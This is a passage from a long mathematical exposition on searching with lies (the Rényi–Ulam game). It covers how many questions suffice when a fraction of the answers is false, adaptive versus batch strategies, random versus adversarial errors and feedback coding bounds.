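The final number can be wrong only if every "yes" in its favour is a lie. Suppose it is wrong, and there are u such answers. Counting the lies in the discarded groups, the Responder has lied at least u + d times, so u + d is at most pn. Repeated questions about the single number add no "no" answers to the list, so the total number of answers is at most 2 log M − 1 + u + 3d. This is less than 2 log M + 3(u + d), and therefore less than 2 log M + 3pn. But the Questioner has asked n questions, and n is at least 2 log M + 1 + 3pn. This is a contradiction, so the final number must be x.

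For 1,024 objects, log M is 10 and the numerator is 21. If a quarter of the answers may be lies, the Questioner needs 21/0.25 = 84 questions, and the Responder may answer 21 of them falsely. At p = 0.3, the formula gives 210 questions and up to 63 lies. At p = 0.33, it gives 2,100 questions.

The strategy is simple but not the shortest possible. For a million objects, rounded up to 2^20, it takes 164 questions at p = 1/4 and 410 at p = 0.3, while the exact values from the previous section show that 95 and 233 are enough. With 95 questions, for example, the Responder can lie 23 times, and 3 × 23 + 26 = 95. No strategy can avoid the steep rise near one third, because n must be at least 3k + 26. If k is close to pn, n must therefore be at least about 26/(1 − 3p), which grows without limit as p approaches one third.

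#### Other strategies with the same limit

Spencer and Winkler's strategy roughly reverses the three-candidate argument. The Questioner ranks the candidates by the number of lies against them, fewest first, and asks whether x has an odd rank. Gupta and colleagues explain that the total number of lies against the three leading candidates then rises by about one per question, except in an early stretch when many candidates still have no lies against them. If all three were still in the game after n questions, their total could be at most 3pn, which is less than n when p is below one third. At most two candidates can therefore remain in a long enough game. Those two have ranks 1 and 2, so every question separates them, and eventually one of them drops out.

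Gupta and colleagues also describe a method called "rewind-if-error", which builds up the binary digits of x one at a time. In the game's terms, the Questioner asks three questions in each round. Are the digits found so far right, with 0 as the next digit? Are they right, with 1 as the next digit? Is there a mistake among them? The true answer to exactly one of these questions is "yes". A single lie leaves either no "yes" or two, so the Questioner ignores the round. Two lies can make the Questioner add a wrong digit or delete a right one, which takes one more round to undo.

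Each lie thus adds at most one round of three questions. The Questioner needs log M rounds plus one for each lie, which comes to 3 log M/(1 − 3p) questions. For 1,024 objects at p = 1/4, that is 120 questions instead of 84.

### One quarter when all questions come at once

In a batch game, the Questioner can notice a contradiction but can't ask more questions to resolve it. As in ordinary coding, if the Responder may lie k times, the codewords of any two objects must differ in at least 2k + 1 places. So to survive a fraction p of lies, the Questioner needs a list of questions where the true answers for any two objects differ on at least about a fraction 2p of the list.

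Plotkin's bound, a result in coding theory from 1960, limits how far apart the codewords can be. For a single question, if the true answer is "yes" for s of the M objects, the question separates s(M − s) pairs. This is largest when the question splits the objects in half, and is then M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in all, so a question separates at most a fraction

M/(2(M − 1))

of them. If M is large, that is barely more than half. Across the whole list, an average pair therefore differs in at most this fraction of places, and the closest pair does no better. The Responder picks the closest pair and gives a string halfway between the two codewords. Each of the two objects then implies lies in only about a quarter of the answers.

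In the batch game, the Questioner can survive a lie fraction above one quarter when the search space is small. If the number of objects, M, is even, the limit is half of Plotkin's fraction, or M/(4(M − 1)), and the Questioner can get as close to it as desired by asking about every split into two equal halves equally often. The limit is one half for two objects, one third for four, 0.3 for six and about 0.253 for a hundred. The adaptive game also has a limit of one third for four objects, but its limit stays there as the search space grows, while the batch limit falls towards one quarter.

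When p is below one quarter, the Questioner can use random questions, much as Rényi did. If a coin toss decides whether each object belongs to the set in a question, about half of the questions separate any given pair of objects. Since 2p is less than one half, a list of n questions, with n proportional to log M, is likely to separate every pair more than 2pn times. At least one such list must therefore exist, and the Questioner can use it.

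When the Responder may lie in up to exactly one quarter of the answers, the batch game becomes very long. Suppose the objects are the 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers. For each set of digit positions that includes the first, the Questioner asks whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. There are 512 such sets, and the Questioner leaves out one, which makes 511 questions. Any two different numbers have different true answers for at least half of the 512 sets, and so for at least 255 of the 511 questions. The Responder may lie 127 times, a quarter of 511 rounded down. The Questioner can still identify the number, because correcting 127 lies requires any two numbers to differ in at least 2 × 127 + 1 = 255 answers. Plotkin's bound, refined for odd distances, shows that no shorter list works. The list also roughly doubles whenever the search space doubles. For 2,048 objects it has 1,023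 questions, while the adaptive strategy of Dhagat and colleagues needs 92, up from 84 for 1,024 objects.

Spencer and Winkler describe the batch rule as one where the Responder sees all the questions before answering. The Responder's advantage under this rule doesn't come from seeing the questions early, because a winning strategy must succeed against every permitted sequence of answers, including the one a Responder would give after correctly guessing the whole list. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues note that for deterministic strategies over a channel, it makes no difference whether the adversary flips each bit as it arrives or waits until the message is complete.

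The Questioner does worse in the batch game because it can't react to answers. In the adaptive game, a Questioner with only two candidates left can use every remaining question to separate them. In the batch game, the Questioner has to choose all its questions before knowing which two candidates those will be, and in a large search space some pair will be separated by at most about half of the questions.

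### One half when lies can't come early

With prefix-bounded lies, the Responder must give enough true answers to be allowed a lie before telling one. It can still save its lies for later, and Aslam and Dhagat point out in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors* that all the errors may occur in the last few answers.

Prefix-bounded lies help the Questioner because candidates drop out much sooner. Suppose p is 0.4, the game has 100 questions, and the first 20 answers all count against a particular object. If only the total number of lies is limited, the object is still a candidate, since the Responder can lie 40 times. With prefix-bounded lies, it dropped out after the first answer, which can't be false because 0.4 of one answer rounds down to zero. The three-candidate argument fails for the same reason, since it depends on one candidate taking up a third of the questions before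 it drops out, and under the prefix rule the Questioner can eliminate that candidate long before then.

#### The cost of saved lies

A simple strategy can still be very slow if the Responder saves lies for later. Suppose the Questioner asks for each binary digit of x repeatedly and accepts the majority answer. After m true answers at p = 0.4, the Responder may have 0.4m lies saved, and gains more while the Questioner asks for the next digit. The majority is only reliable if the Questioner repeats that question about 4m times, so each digit makes the game about five times as long. The first two digits take one question each, because both answers must be true. The total number of questions then rises to 7, 32, 157 and so on with each further digit, and a search among 1,024 objects takes 488,282 questions.

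This method generally multiplies the length of the game by about 1/(1 − 2p) for each digit, so the number of questions grows as a power of M. The exponent grows without limit as p approaches one half. This was the best known guarantee for p of one third or more until Aslam and Dhagat, and independently Spencer and Winkler, showed that a number of questions proportional to log M is enough for every p below one half.

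Aslam and Dhagat's strategy uses majority votes only once few candidates remain. The Questioner first groups the candidates by the number of lies against them and splits every group in half with each question. After m questions, an average candidate would have m/2 lies against it, above the limit of pm. Nearly all the candidates therefore drop out, and after a number of questions proportional to log M, the number left is at most proportional to log M.

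The splits become less even as the groups shrink, so the Questioner now lines up the candidates in order and puts every second one in the set. This again takes a number of questions proportional to log M, and it leaves at most about 4/(1 − 2p) candidates, which is 20 for p = 0.4. The Questioner can find x among these 20 with five questions, each settled by majority vote. Each vote can still multiply the length of the game, but the number of votes no longer depends on M, so the total stays proportional to log M. The constant becomes very large as p approaches one half.

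#### At one half and in a batch

If the limit on lies is exactly half of the answers so far, then to survive, the Responder needs one answer that counts against neither of two objects. With three objects, the Responder begins with an answer that is true for at least two of them, b and c. The answer to each later question that separates b from c must count against one of them, and the Responder alternates, starting with b. After two answers, b has at most one lie against it. After three answers, b and c have at most one each, and after five, at most two each. Neither ever has lies in more than half of the answers so far, so the Questioner can never decide between them. With only two objects, the Questioner can separate them with the first question, and the answer must be true, so it identifies the object.

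If lies are prefix-bounded, the Questioner can win even a batch game whenever the fraction of lies, p, is below one half. The majority-vote strategy doesn't use any answer to choose a later question, so the Questioner can decide beforehand how many times to ask about each digit and submit the whole list at once. Pelc showed that a number of questions proportional to log M is enough in this game if p is below one quarter. From one quarter up to one half, the number grows as a power of M. Hearing the answers one at a time therefore speeds up the search but isn't necessary for winning under this limit.

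### How much feedback does one third require?

If the limit applies only to the total number of lies, the Questioner needs some feedback to get past one quarter. In the strategies above, the Questioner reacts after every answer or every few answers, which on a noisy channel means sending back at least as many bits as the message contains. Gupta and colleagues showed that for a message of b bits, which corresponds to a search space of 2^b objects, the receiver only has to send back a number of bits proportional to log b. The receiver can send them in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the length of the message, and the code then survives any chosen fraction of flips below one third.

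The end of the transmission shows how so few bits can be enough. Suppose the message has 2^20 bits, just over a million, and the receiver has narrowed it down to two candidates. The receiver can send back one position where they differ, which takes 20 bits, rather than a whole candidate. The sender then repeats the bit in that position until the end, so every remaining transmission separates the two candidates, as in the last phase of Spencer and Winkler's strategy.

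Before that, the receiver has to reduce a huge number of candidates to two. The sender begins with an ordinary error-correcting code whose codewords differ in about half of their places. With this code, the adversary can keep only a limited number of messages from quickly accumulating flips. Once those few have fewer flips than the rest, the receiver names enough positions to tell them apart, and the sender can work out which group the real message belongs to. They then play a short version of the adaptive game with these groups as the objects. If other candidates come to have as few flips as those in play, the sender and receiver switch back to the ordinary code. They alternate in this way until only two candidates remain.

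In the game, each round of feedback begins a new batch of questions. Pelc had asked in a survey how many batches the Questioner needs to do essentially as well as in the fully adaptive game. Gupta and colleagues' result gives one answer, since a fixed number of batches is enough to bring the fraction of lies the Questioner can survive within any chosen distance of one third. The Questioner may need more questions than in the fully adaptive game, but only by a constant factor.

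A code with much less feedback can't tolerate more than a quarter of its bits being flipped. If the feedback is very short, the receiver can send only a few different feedback strings. Gupta and colleagues prove that the code must then rely on a single feedback string to keep every pair apart in some large group of messages. Once that string is fixed, the sender is using an ordinary code, and Plotkin's bound implies that at least two codewords in a large group differ in not much more than half their places. An adversary can therefore make those two indistinguishable to the receiver by flipping about a quarter of the bits.

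Feedback also helps below one quarter, where the receiver can recover the message without it. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023) notes that full feedback raises the channel's zero-error capacity for every fraction of flips between zero and one third. This capacity is the largest number of message bits per transmitted bit that the receiver can recover with certainty. In the game, a higher capacity means that the Questioner needs fewer questions to find an object in a large search space.

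The number of feedback rounds must grow as the fraction of flips approaches one third. Suppose a code has a fixed number of rounds. If the first round comes early, the adversary can overwrite everything the sender transmitted before it. This takes few flips and makes that round useless, so the code effectively has one round fewer. If the first round comes late, the adversary can leave the receiver with three candidates by flipping little more than a quarter of the bits before it. The three-candidate attack then flips a third of the remaining bits. In both cases the adversary flips less than a third of the bits in total, so for any fixed number of rounds the limit is strictly below one third.

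## Why can random errors be far more frequent than adversarial lies?

If the rules limit only the total number of lies, an opponent who may lie in a third of the answers can stop the Questioner from ever finding one object among five. Random errors do much less damage. Even if 40% of answers are false, a Questioner who accepts a small risk of being wrong can find one object among a million, or any larger number, by asking enough questions.

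### The price of random errors

Suppose each answer is false with probability p, independently of the question and of all other answers. The number of questions then depends on the entropy of p,

H(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 2. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the Questioner is about whether a given answer is false. It is 0 if p is 0, about 0.47 if p is 10%, and 1 if p is one half. Pelc gives the theorem that Rényi proved in 1961 for random questions. To find the object with any fixed probability short of certainty, the Questioner needs

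(log M + o(log M))/(1 − H(p))

questions, where o(log M) stands for a term that becomes negligible next to log M as the search space grows. The required probability affects only this smaller term. In a large enough search space, being right 99.9% of the time takes hardly more questions than being right 60% of the time.

The formula comes from a count much like the volume bound. About pn of the n answers are false, and there are about 2^(H(p)n) ways to choose which ones, so each object can produce about 2^(H(p)n) likely sequences of answers. The Questioner can tell the objects apart only if their sequences hardly overlap, and there are 2^n sequences in all. M × 2^(H(p)n) can therefore be at most about 2^n, so n is at least about log M/(1 − H(p)). Each answer carries one bit, and the Questioner uses H(p) of it to work out whether the answer is false. At p = 10%, this leaves 0.53 bits for finding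 the object, and at p = 40% only 0.03. For a million objects, the formula gives about 38 questions at 10% and about 690 at 40%, ignoring the smaller term.

If p is just below one half, say 1/2 − ε, each doubling of the search space requires about 0.35/ε² more questions. This number grows without limit as p approaches one half, but it is finite for any smaller p.

When errors are random, the Questioner gains little from hearing the answers one at a time. Rényi's questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the Questioner could ask them all at once, and no adaptive strategy improves on the main term in the number of questions needed. But against an opponent, adaptive questions raise the tolerable fraction of lies from one quarter to one third. Rényi (1965) found in *On the Theory of Random Search* that random questions are also almost as good as the best strategy when every answer is true,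 and usually much simpler to carry out.

### Reweighting the candidates

An adaptive Questioner can do equally well by applying Bayes' rule. Each candidate has a weight, its probability given the answers so far. The Questioner asks about a set whose weight is as close as possible to half the total. After the answer, the Questioner multiplies the weight of every candidate consistent with it by 1 − p and the weight of every other candidate by p, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

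In the game with four numbers and p = 10%, the weights might develop like this:

| Question | Answer | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Is x in {1, 2}? | yes | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Is x in {1, 3}? | yes | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Is x equal to 1? | no | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% |

The weights depend on the same tally as in the game with lies, the number of answers against each candidate. Each answer against a candidate divides its weight by (1 − p)/p, here 9, relative to the candidates that agree with the answer. The number 4 would drop out after two answers if only one lie were allowed, but here it keeps a small weight, which can rise again if later answers favour it.

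When the set holds exactly half the weight, the answer reduces the Questioner's uncertainty about x by 1 − H(p) bits on average. An even split is not always possible, for instance when one number has 81% of the weight. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, dealt with this problem for comparison questions. Their Questioner picks the cut-off closest to an even split, repeats that question for a while, and sets the object at the cut-off aside for a second phase. If δ is the acceptable risk of a wrong result, this takes

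(log M + O(√(log M · log(1/δ))) + O(log(1/δ)))/(1 − H(p))

questions. Comparison questions therefore cost no more than arbitrary ones in the main term. Dereniowski and colleagues also pointed out a gap in an earlier proof of the same constant. That proof had treated certain answers as independent, although the Questioner had chosen the questions in the light of earlier answers.

Reweighting takes fewer questions than checking every answer by majority vote. If a search takes R questions when all the answers are true, the Questioner can handle random errors by repeating each question about log R times. Some tasks can't avoid this extra factor, such as deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd, as Gu, Li and Xu (2026) recount in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*. Deciding whether the string contains any ones doesn't require it, and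 neither does searching for an object.

Researchers are still working on the exact constants for such tasks. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, describe binary search and sorting as active topics, and they settled the constant for deciding whether at least k of n bits are 1. In binary search, part of the remaining cost depends on the acceptable risk. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that with comparison questions the average number is at least

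(1 − δ) log M/(1 − H(p)) + 2 log(1/δ)/((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)),

up to a factor that tends to 1. If the Questioner wants to reduce the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, this bound rises by about 8 questions at p = 10% and by about 170 at p = 40%.

The error rate may also depend on the question. Suppose the Questioner wants to find the median of a fluctuating quantity by asking whether a new reading is at most c. If c is near the median, the answer is almost a coin toss, so the Questioner has to accept a cut-off where the chance of a "yes" is within ε of one half. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses a search of this kind. For a fixed risk of error, the search needs at most a constant multiple of (log n)/ε² questions for n possible cut-offs, so halving ε makes the bound four times as large.

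### The best rate against an opponent

Now suppose that the Responder chooses the lies and may falsify up to a fraction f of the answers. The game is adaptive, and only the total number of lies counts. For a large search space, the most information the Questioner can get about the object, in bits per answer, is

- 1 − H(f), if f is at most 1/(3 + √5), or about 19.1%
- (1 − 3f) log((1 + √5)/2), if f is between 19.1% and one third
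- zero, if f is larger.

The number (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and its logarithm is 0.694. *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback* (Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev, 2020) reports that Berlekamp proved that no strategy can beat these rates and that the Questioner can reach the second one. Kamil Zigangirov later proved that the Questioner can reach the first.

The first rate is the same as for random errors because both come from counting the ways to place the errors. The Responder can place fn lies anywhere, in about 2^(H(f)n) ways, so the volume bound again gives log M/(1 − H(f)) questions. Choosing the positions deliberately doesn't help the Responder as long as the Questioner can keep splitting the volume evenly.

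Above 19.1%, the volume bound underestimates how many more questions each additional lie requires. By volume alone, that number is about 3.7 at f = 10%, exactly 3 at 19.1% and 2.5 at 30%. But Berlekamp also proved that each additional lie requires at least three more questions when there are three or more objects, for the reason we saw in the position with three candidates. Where the volume bound gives fewer than three, this second bound is stricter, and the rate falls in a straight line to zero at one third. In the game with a million numbers, the second bound becomes the stricter one when 9 of 53 answers, or 17%, are false. For larger search spaces, the change comes closer to 19.1%.

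#### Why the golden ratio appears

A coding method by Rudolf Ahlswede, Christian Deppe and Vladimir Lebedev explains the straight line. On a noisy channel with feedback, the sender first translates the message into a string with no two consecutive zeros, so that two zeros in a row can serve as a delete signal. Whenever the receiver sees them, it deletes both zeros and the bit before them. The sender learns through the feedback what the receiver has, and transmits zeros whenever the receiver's string contains a mistake.

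*A Practical Coding Scheme for the BSC with Feedback* (Wu and Wagner, 2021) gives an example in which the sender's string is 011010. An adversary flips the third bit, so the receiver has 010. The sender transmits a zero, and the receiver now has 0100. Deleting the last three bits leaves 0, which is a correct beginning, so the sender continues from the second bit.

Each flip uses up three transmitted bits, so at least (1 − 3f)n bits of the string get through. The numbers of strings of each length without two consecutive zeros are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, starting at length one. Their number grows by a factor close to the golden ratio with each added bit, so each bit of the string carries 0.694 bits of the message. The method therefore sends at least 0.694(1 − 3f) message bits per transmitted bit, which is the straight line. In the game, it takes about 1.44/(1 − 3f) questions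 per doubling of the search space, while the strategy of Dhagat and colleagues, which also discards up to three answers per lie, takes 2/(1 − 3f).

Reweighting the candidates also works against an opponent. *Feedback Insertion-Deletion Codes* (Maringer, Polyanskii and colleagues, 2020) gives a more detailed version of Zigangirov's proof, which concerns a strategy by Michael Horstein. After each answer, the Questioner multiplies the weights of the candidates that agree with it by one factor and all other weights by a second factor, and the two factors add up to 2. If f is below 19.1%, the factors are close to 2(1 − f) and 2f, as for random errors with probability f. If f is larger, they stay near 1.618 and 0.382, as if only 19.1% of the answers were lies. With these factors, a true answer multiplies the weight of the right object by the golden ratio, and a lie divides it by the square of the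 golden ratio. One lie therefore cancels two true answers, so the weight is unchanged after three answers if one of them is a lie.

#### How large the gap is

The following table shows how many questions the Questioner needs for each doubling of a large search space, with the best strategy in each case:

| False answers | Random errors | Adversarial lies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
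| 25% | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| 33% | 11.8 | 144 |
| 40% | 34 | impossible |
| 45% | 138 | impossible |

When up to 19.1% of answers are false, the Questioner needs no more questions against an opponent who chooses the lies than against random errors, and can still be certain of the final answer. Between 19.1% and one third, the opponent forces the Questioner to ask more questions than random errors would. The Questioner needs 9% more at a lie fraction of one quarter and 71% more at 30%, and the increase grows without limit as the fraction approaches one third. From one third to one half, the Questioner can find the answer only if the errors are random.

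The figures describe the limit for very large search spaces. With a million objects and 30% lies, the rate in the table would give about 287 questions, but the exact number is 233.

### What gives the opponent an advantage

A Questioner facing random errors only has to be right with high probability, while one facing an opponent has to be certain. The opponent can also decide whether to lie based on the question, and can lie many times in a row.

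Accepting some risk of a wrong answer doesn't raise the limit of one third, even if the Questioner chooses questions by tossing coins. Suppose the object is equally likely to be a, b or c, and the Responder may lie in slightly more than a third of the answers. As before, the Responder can keep two of the three objects in the game until the end. The Responder chooses answers without regard to which object is right, and abandons this strategy only if it would require more lies than allowed. With probability 2/3, the right object is one of the two that remain, and the Questioner can only guess between them. The Questioner is therefore wrong at least a third of the time overall, however long the game lasts.

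To play this way, the Responder has to know each question, because the answer that helps it depends on which of the three candidates are in the set. Random errors don't favour any candidate. Suppose 40% of the answers are false at random and the Questioner asks 1,000 questions that separate b from c. If b is the right object, about 400 answers will count against b and about 600 against c. An adversarial Responder can bring both counts to about 500 by telling 100 more lies on these questions and 100 fewer on questions that don't separate b from c.

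#### The timing of the lies

The opponent can also concentrate lies on one part of the search. Suppose the Questioner asks for each of twenty binary digits 25 times, 500 questions in all, and takes the majority answer for each. If every answer is false with probability one quarter, the majority is wrong about a given digit only about 0.3% of the time, and all twenty digits are right about 93% of the time. An opponent can defeat this strategy with 13 lies, or 2.6% of the answers, by telling them all about the same digit.

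Better strategies don't fail so easily, but the same freedom helps the Responder against all of them. The prefix-bounded rule only stops the Responder from lying too early. The Responder still hears every question and the Questioner still has to be certain, but the threshold rises from one third to one half. The whole difference between the two limits therefore comes from the Responder's ability to lie early.

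### Hiding the questions

The Questioner can also reach one half without any restriction on timing, if whoever places the errors doesn't know which answer belongs to which question. Suppose a truthful person answers a batch of questions, and a saboteur can then falsify a fraction f of the answers on their way to the Questioner. The saboteur has to choose the positions in advance, for example the first 200 out of 500.

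The Questioner prepares a list of questions that works well for random errors and secretly shuffles it. Once the Questioner restores the original order, the false answers are randomly placed, whatever positions the saboteur chose, so they do about as much damage as independent errors with probability f. The Questioner therefore needs about log M/(1 − H(f)) questions and can succeed with high probability for any f below one half. If the saboteur knew the order, lies in slightly more than a quarter of the answers could defeat any list for a large search space.

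A saboteur who sees the answers before choosing which ones to falsify might learn something from them. To prevent this, the Questioner can toss a coin for each question to decide whether to ask "is x in A?" or "is x outside A?". To the saboteur, every answer is then equally likely to be yes or no. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) describes the same method for sending messages. The sender shuffles the bits and flips a random selection of them, and the receiver undoes both steps using a secret they share. The message then gets through at a rate close to 1 − H(f), even though an adversary chooses the errors. Michael Langberg called codes that use such a shared secret "private codes".

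A completely random order for a long message requires a long secret, but Richard Lipton showed that a short one is enough if the adversary has limited computing power. The sender and receiver can use it as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which produces an order that the adversary can't distinguish from a random one. According to *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009), they don't need a shared secret if the receiver has a private key and the sender knows the matching public key.

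In the ordinary Rényi–Ulam game, shuffling the questions doesn't help, because the Responder both reads the questions and tells the lies. A Responder who reads "is x in {1, 2}?" knows what a lie would achieve, regardless of where the question stood in the original list. Shuffling helps only when the errors come from a source other than the person who answers.

The Questioner's choices must also be unpredictable. Pelc describes games in which the Responder commits to a pattern of lies before the first question. This commitment doesn't weaken the Responder if the Questioner uses a fixed list of questions that the Responder knows, because the Responder can work out in advance where the lies will do the most harm. The commitment helps only a Questioner who randomises and accepts a small risk of failure.

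#### Partial knowledge

An adversary who sees only some of the transmitted bits may do no more harm than random errors. *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (2022) reviews results for an adversary who sees a fraction r of the bits before choosing which ones to flip. If the adversary can flip a fraction f of the bits, and r is below 1 − H(f), where H is the binary entropy function, the message can still get through at the full rate for random errors, which is also 1 − H(f). This holds even if the adversary picks which bits to see. For example, an adversary who can flip 10% of the bits gains nothing from seeing half of them, since 1 − H(0.1) is 0.53. The threshold falls as the adversary flips more bits, to just under 19% with 25% flips and less than 3% with 40%.

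### Errors that depend on one another

Many real errors are neither independent nor deliberate. If a broken test keeps giving the same wrong result, repeating it and taking a majority vote doesn't help. Rényi's random questions can still work if the errors on different questions are independent, because in a large search space the Questioner is very unlikely to ask about the same set twice.

Errors can also come in runs, for example when a meter works for weeks and then fails for an afternoon. Ruling out long runs of errors isn't enough to make the search possible. Suppose the Responder may lie as often as they like, but never twice in a row. The Responder can then alternate between answers that point to candidate a and answers that point to candidate b. No two consecutive answers are false whichever candidate is right, so the Questioner can't tell the two apart. Pelc reports a theorem about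 rules that forbid one particular pattern of consecutive true and false answers. Apart from the trivial cases of never lying and always lying, such a rule makes the search possible only if it forbids a lie right after a true answer, or a true answer right after a lie.

Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, developed a model that lies between independent errors and an opponent. Let P(w) be the probability of a sequence w of true and false answers if the errors were independent. Xu allows any source of errors for which the actual probability of every opening sequence w is at most

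D × P(w)^s,

where D is at least 1 and s is between 0 and 1. If s and D are both 1, the errors must be independent. If s is smaller, the source can behave randomly for a while and later produce an error that is certain to happen. Such a source may react to everything that has happened in the search so far, as an opponent would, but each certain error uses up some of the randomness it has saved.

Xu's Questioner searches by repeated halving but keeps checking earlier steps. At each stage, the Questioner uses two questions to test whether x is still in the current interval and a third to choose between its two halves. The Questioner repeats each question a fixed number of times and takes the majority answer. If a test fails, the Questioner goes back one step. Before accepting a final result, the Questioner must pass a long series of further tests, with more tests for objects that take more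 steps to reach.

Xu proved that this strategy keeps the risk of a wrong result below any chosen level η as long as s is at or above a certain threshold, which depends on the error rate. If h is the number of halvings needed to reach x, let

K = h + log D + log(1/η) + 1.

At the threshold, the average number of questions is at most proportional to K³. For any fixed s above the threshold, it is at most proportional to K, as it would be with independent errors. For an error rate of 10%, Xu's formula gives a threshold of about 0.92. A source of that strength has to behave randomly for roughly 85 answers, on average, before it can lie with certainty once.

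Xu also studied local search, in which an algorithm tries to solve a logical formula by changing one variable at a time. The threshold is sharp for this algorithm, because for some formulas a source below the threshold can keep it from ever finishing. For the search with false answers, Xu proved only that the strategy works at or above the threshold, and suspects it may also work somewhat below it.

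## How do the permitted questions and the required answer change the limit?

So far, the Questioner could usually ask about any set of objects and had to name the right one at the end. Real tests often allow only certain questions, and sometimes a short list of candidates is good enough. Restricting the questions can lower the tolerable fraction of lies from one third to almost zero, while accepting a short list can raise it to nearly one half.

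### One digit at a time

If the objects are numbers in binary, the simplest questions ask for single digits, such as "is the fourth digit a 1?". When every answer is true, no other questions do better. But Dhagat and colleagues proved that if a fixed fraction of the answers, however small, may be lies, digit questions fail once the numbers are long enough.

Suppose the numbers have b digits and the Responder may lie k times in a game of n questions. In the adaptive game, the Questioner can win with digit questions if and only if

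n ≥ b(k + 1) + k.

That many questions are enough because the Questioner can ask about each digit until the same answer has come up k + 1 times. That answer must be true, since k + 1 lies would break the rules. The search therefore uses b(k + 1) true answers and at most k false ones.

With fewer questions, the Responder wins by concentrating the lies on one digit. At first, the Responder says "no" to everything, and the Questioner can't be sure that a digit is 0 until it has received k + 1 "no" answers. If the game reaches a point where only one digit is unsettled, with k "no" answers, the Questioner has asked at least b(k + 1) − 1 questions, so at most k remain. From then on, the Responder says "yes" to questions about that digit and "no" to all others. The k "no" answers about the digit are lies if it is 1, and the "yes" answers, of which there are at most k, are lies if it is 0, so the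 Questioner can't tell which it is. If the game ends before this point, at least one digit is still unsettled because it has received at most k "no" answers.

If the Responder may lie in a fraction p of the answers, k is about pn, and the number of digits the Questioner can recover is at most about

(1 − p)/p.

At p = 10%, this is nine digits, or 512 numbers. Nineteen questions are enough for nine digits, because the Responder can lie only once and 9 × 2 + 1 = 19. No game is long enough for ten digits. In a game of 100 questions, for example, the Responder can lie ten times, so each digit needs eleven matching answers, and ten digits need at least 110. In a game of 1,000 questions, each digit needs 101, and ten digits need at least 1,010.

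With 100 questions, the Questioner can ask about each digit only ten or so times, so a Responder who may lie in a tenth of the answers can falsify every answer about one digit. For numbers with twenty digits, the tolerable fraction of lies is only 1/21, or 4.8%. If any question is allowed, the Questioner can find one number among a million in 29 questions when up to 10% of the answers may be lies, because the Responder can lie only twice.

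In the batch game, the Questioner can't ask extra questions about a digit when its answers conflict. Each digit therefore takes 2k + 1 questions, so the limit is about 1/(2p) digits, or five at p = 10%.

Digit questions still work for any lie fraction below one half if lies are prefix-bounded. In the strategy of Dhagat and colleagues, the Questioner keeps asking about a digit until all the candidates with one of its two values have dropped out. This is faster than a separate majority vote on each digit because the tallies from earlier digits still count. At p = 0.4, the number of questions is at most proportional to M^0.74, compared with M^2.32 for majority votes.

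### Questions that combine several facts

The Questioner can protect every digit by asking about several at once, for example by asking whether the number of ones in a chosen set of digits is odd. The batch of 511 questions for a lie fraction of one quarter works this way. Changing any digit in the set changes the true answer, so even two numbers that differ in only one digit have different true answers to about half of the questions. To hide that digit, the Responder has to falsify about a quarter of all the answers. If the Questioner instead asks about one digit at a time, each equally often, the two numbers have different true answers to only one question in b.

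Niven's 25 questions, which identify one number among a million despite one lie, use this kind of protection. Each digit affects the answer to its own question and to at least two of the five checks, so it can still be recovered if one answer is a lie.

Questions can also combine digits with "and", as in "does x begin with 1011?", where the true answer is yes only if all four digits are right. The contradiction strategy of Dhagat and colleagues, which works for any lie fraction below one third, uses questions of this kind to ask about halves of intervals. If the Questioner has accepted a wrong first digit, every later question includes that digit, so true answers will expose the mistake. Single-digit questions don't test the earlier digits again.

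Dhagat and colleagues took this as evidence that a Questioner with a limited set of basic questions does better by combining them. But combining them with "and" isn't enough in the batch game. If two numbers differ only in their last digit, the only beginnings that tell them apart are the complete numbers themselves. A million numbers form half a million such pairs, and the Questioner would have to ask about each pair many times.

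### Comparisons

A comparison, such as "is x below 24?", also tests several digits together. In the adaptive game, the threshold is still one third when only comparisons are allowed, but the strategy of Dhagat and colleagues then needs more questions. A "yes" to "is x between 16 and 31?" bounds x on both sides, while the answer to a comparison bounds it on only one.

Their simplest comparison strategy works for lie fractions below one quarter. The Questioner keeps a series of shrinking intervals, each with one answer supporting its left end and another supporting its right end. Suppose the answers so far place x between 16 and 31. The Questioner asks whether x is below 24, and the answer is "yes". The Questioner then checks the other end by asking whether x is below 16. If the answer is "no", the two new answers support the interval from 16 to 23. If it is "yes", it contradicts the earlier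 answer about 16, and the Questioner discards the two old answers and the two new ones. Each contradiction thus uses up four answers, at least one of which is a lie, and the search takes

2(log M + 1)/(1 − 4p)

questions. For 1,024 objects at p = 10%, that is 37, compared with 30 for questions about intervals.

To raise the limit from one quarter to one third, the Questioner confirms each interval several times before halving it. Most contradictions then use up only three answers: the two that supported the interval and the new one that contradicts them. This strategy takes 8 log M/(1 − 3p)² questions. For 1,024 objects at p = 1/4, it takes 1,280 questions, compared with 84 for a strategy that uses interval questions. Researchers have since found shorter comparison strategies, including one by Albers and Damaschke, reported by Pelc, in which the number of questions per doubling of the search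 space approaches one as p approaches zero.

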